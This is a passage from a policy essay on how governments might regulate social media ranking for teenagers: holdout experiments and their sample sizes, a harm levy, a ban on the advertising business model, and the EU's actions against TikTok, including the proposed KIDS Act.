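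| Change to detect | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% among all teenagers | 13,500 |
| From 10% to 9.5%, because half their viewing is on accounts the test misses | 55,000 |
| From 40% to 36% among the 5% most at risk, identified beforehand | 2,300 |
| The same benefit to the 5%, measured as an average over everyone (10% to 9.8%) | 350,000 |

People also drop out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the last survey got 22% as many responses as the first. At that rate, the test in the first row would have to start with about 61,000 teenagers in each group. The largest platforms could manage this in a big country, but a small platform couldn't, so the duty would probably have to apply only to large services.

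The last two rows describe the same benefit, but detecting it in the average takes about 150 times as many answers. This is a good reason for the rule in the institute's *Better Feeds Webinar Deck* (2025) that platforms should measure and report harms to at-risk groups. But identifying the girls most at risk means asking them about eating and self-image, so it matters who holds their answers.

The company would have to hold the viewing records, since it runs the feed. The independent body could hold the survey answers and match them to the two groups using random codes. If the company had the answers, it could train its recommender on them, or end the experiment on a day when the results looked good. A government that held both would have a record of what each teenager watches and how she feels about it. An auditor would also need to confirm that the groups were alike at the start, and that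 the company hadn't let the old feed get worse to make the new one look better. Outside researchers could help with that, using the data access EU law gives them or the browser-extension methods in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024).

The most serious difficulty is that the holdout group stays on a feed that lawmakers consider harmful. Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin reports that, according to an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg, Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. No regulator should order a test like that. A defensible test would ask teenagers and their parents for consent, keep the same content filters in both groups, involve no more people than the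 calculation requires, and stop early if one group was clearly doing worse. Where possible, the company should run the test before the general launch, giving the new ranking to a random group while everyone else keeps the feed they would have had anyway.

Once the company knows what the regulator measures, it can manipulate the measurement. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers would say that posts made them feel worse about their bodies. If 200 of those 1,000 quit the platform and the survey covers only those who remain, the share falls from 10% to 8.2% even though nobody's feed has improved. That drop is bigger than the one to be detected in the first row of the table. The survey therefore has to follow everyone in the original groups, including those who leave. The company might also show gentler posts in the week of the survey, so the survey dates should be random and the questions' wording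 should vary.

Commission officials kept their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms couldn't game them. But a company is entitled to know what the law requires of it, so a regulator should publish the outcomes it cares about and keep only the test dates and exact questions secret.

Passing the test would show that the new ranking is better for teenagers than the old one on the outcomes measured, but not what the recommender maximises. That improvement may be enough for a legislature that mainly wants less harm.

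### A tax on harm

*Why the under-16 social media ban needs a price tag* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026) proposes a levy that rises with a platform's "Harmful Content Exposure Rate". The rate is the share of impressions (each showing of a post to a user) that fall into harm categories defined by Ofcom. Independent auditors would calculate it from anonymised data. The government would first set audit standards, then run a 12-month pilot in which platforms report their rates without paying, and then collect the levy through the UK's existing Digital Services Tax. Platforms could lower their rates without removing any posts by showing harmful ones less often.

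A levy changes the company's incentive more directly than the other designs, and it covers adults. Suppose a harmful diet video earns 1.2 pence per view and the best harmless replacement earns 1.0 pence. A levy of more than 0.2 pence per harmful view would make the replacement more profitable. The levy can be much smaller than the revenue from harmful posts because the replacement also makes money.

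The levy effectively sets λ, the penalty on harm in the formula used earlier for the UK's content filters. Like those filters, it would not lower the heated argument's ranking unless Ofcom put the argument in a harm category.

The proposed rate is also easy to dilute. If two of the 100 posts a user sees are harmful, a platform can halve its rate by showing another 100 harmless clips. The user still sees both harmful posts and now scrolls for twice as long, so the levy might reward endless feeds. Charging per harmful view would fix that. An average also hides the few teenagers who see 40 diet videos a day, though a higher charge for repeated exposure could help. Disputes over labels would be harder to avoid. In Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit, the software and the people labelling videos often disagreed, and under the levy each disagreement would affect a tax bill.

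### A ban on the business model

In *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough*, the media scholar Nick Couldry (2026) proposes instead to ban "toxic business models that seek to exploit and steer social attention".

A statute would need to define such a business model. It might forbid platforms from selling advertising that earns more the longer people stay, or from targeting it with behavioural profiles. Auditors could then check compliance in a company's contracts and accounts, which they know how to read, whereas few can interpret a recommender. The company might respond by charging for subscriptions. That would weaken its reason to maximise viewing time but probably wouldn't remove it, because people who stop watching eventually cancel. Netflix, for example, built its business on subscriptions and still uses autoplay.

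A ban on the advertising business model would make a better objective cheaper to adopt, but the chips model suggests that someone would still have to find one. The ban would also end free services for people who can't afford a subscription, unless public money replaced the advertising.

### How far has the EU gone?

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Guidelines advise against relying on implicit signals for minors | Not binding |
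| February 2026 | Commission finds against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender | Preliminary |
| April 2026 | Commission finds that Meta does too little about under-13s on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | Commission finds against TikTok on the protection of minors | Preliminary |
| September 2026 | Commission proposes the KIDS Act | Needs agreement from Parliament and Council |
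| 6 November 2026 | Commission finds against TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary |
| 11 November 2026 | Commission proposes the Digital Fairness Act | Needs agreement from Parliament and Council |

The findings rest on the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In November the Commission objected that TikTok recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even when the subject is sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

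Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which can do harm through repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, read internal documents, and said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

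The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. That would go further than anything in the Australian or UK bans. But TikTok can still contest the Commission's findings, which it has called "fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

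No authority seems to have ordered a platform to change its ranking objective yet. The closest binding result in the EU is TikTok's 2024 commitment to withdraw a feature of its TikTok Lite app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. Commission officials say that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama doesn't address the recommender as deeply as their case does.

The KIDS Act would combine an age limit with rules for the design of the feed. Children under 15 couldn't open their own accounts on services with at least one of five risky features, which include a recommender based on profiling. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day. Platforms would have six months to disable existing accounts whose holders are under 15 or can't show their age. The ban again depends on a service's features, but Dreyer points out in *Der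 geplante EU KIDS Act* that every large platform currently has at least one of the five. The design rules would also cover people who watch without an account, but the age limit wouldn't.

Those rules could matter more than the age limit to people who remain on the platforms. They apply to every user unless the platform has established that the person is over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). The girl's seventeen-year-old brother could have an account and would get the new kind of feed, as would his parents until they proved their age.

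The Digital Fairness Act is consumer law, so it would also protect adults. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that it would add an off switch for addictive features. Like Australia's opt-out, the switch would leave the ranking unchanged for everyone who doesn't use it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the act's ideas but question whether it can protect consumers effectively.

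### Should governments have this power?

One objection is that regulators don't know enough to choose an objective. Even Facebook's engineers chose the wrong one in 2018, and the experiments on new objectives provide little evidence about teenagers. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, points out that engagement ranking isn't bad for everyone, because people who come back for years probably get some value from it (Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

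Most of these designs don't require a regulator to write a formula, however. Medicines regulators leave companies to develop drugs but require them to show that a drug works and is safe enough to sell, and a holdout duty would treat feeds in much the same way. The KIDS Act also puts the burden of proof on platforms. Somebody still has to choose the outcomes and decide how to trade them off. When a trade-off would make a feed better for society but less pleasant to use, an elected legislature should decide. Given how little anyone knows about how feeds affect teenagers, it would be sensible to require the experiments first and set binding targets later.

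The risk of government abuse is harder to address. A government that can tax showings of "harmful" posts could add criticism of its policies to the list, and fewer people would see those posts even though nobody had deleted them. This power wouldn't be safe with a state just because companies already have it and answer to few people for how they use it. The risk varies greatly by design. A harm levy depends on judgments about political posts, unlike a rule about viewing time or a survey about sleep and body image. A legislature should therefore write the levy's harm categories into the statute and keep political opinion out of them. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably rule out many versions of the levy.

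Supporters of age limits can also argue that their remedy is faster. Australia's ban took effect about a year after it passed. Commission officials spent two and a half years developing the tools for their TikTok investigation and have reached only a preliminary finding. Dittmer, who wants design rules instead of teen bans, calls slow enforcement the Digital Services Act's great weakness, because regulators have to prove a breach without clear standards.

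But a law that passes quickly doesn't necessarily protect children quickly, as the first months of Australia's ban showed. A clear rule on ranking signals could also be quick to enforce, since test accounts might reveal a breach within a week.

Governments can also set an age limit and regulate ranking together, as the KIDS Act would, but there is a risk that only the age limit survives negotiations intact. Dreyer observes that press coverage of the proposal has mostly focused on the age of 15. Parliament and the Council could keep that age and weaken Article 10 so that it forbids only feeds based "solely" on engagement, and few parents would notice.
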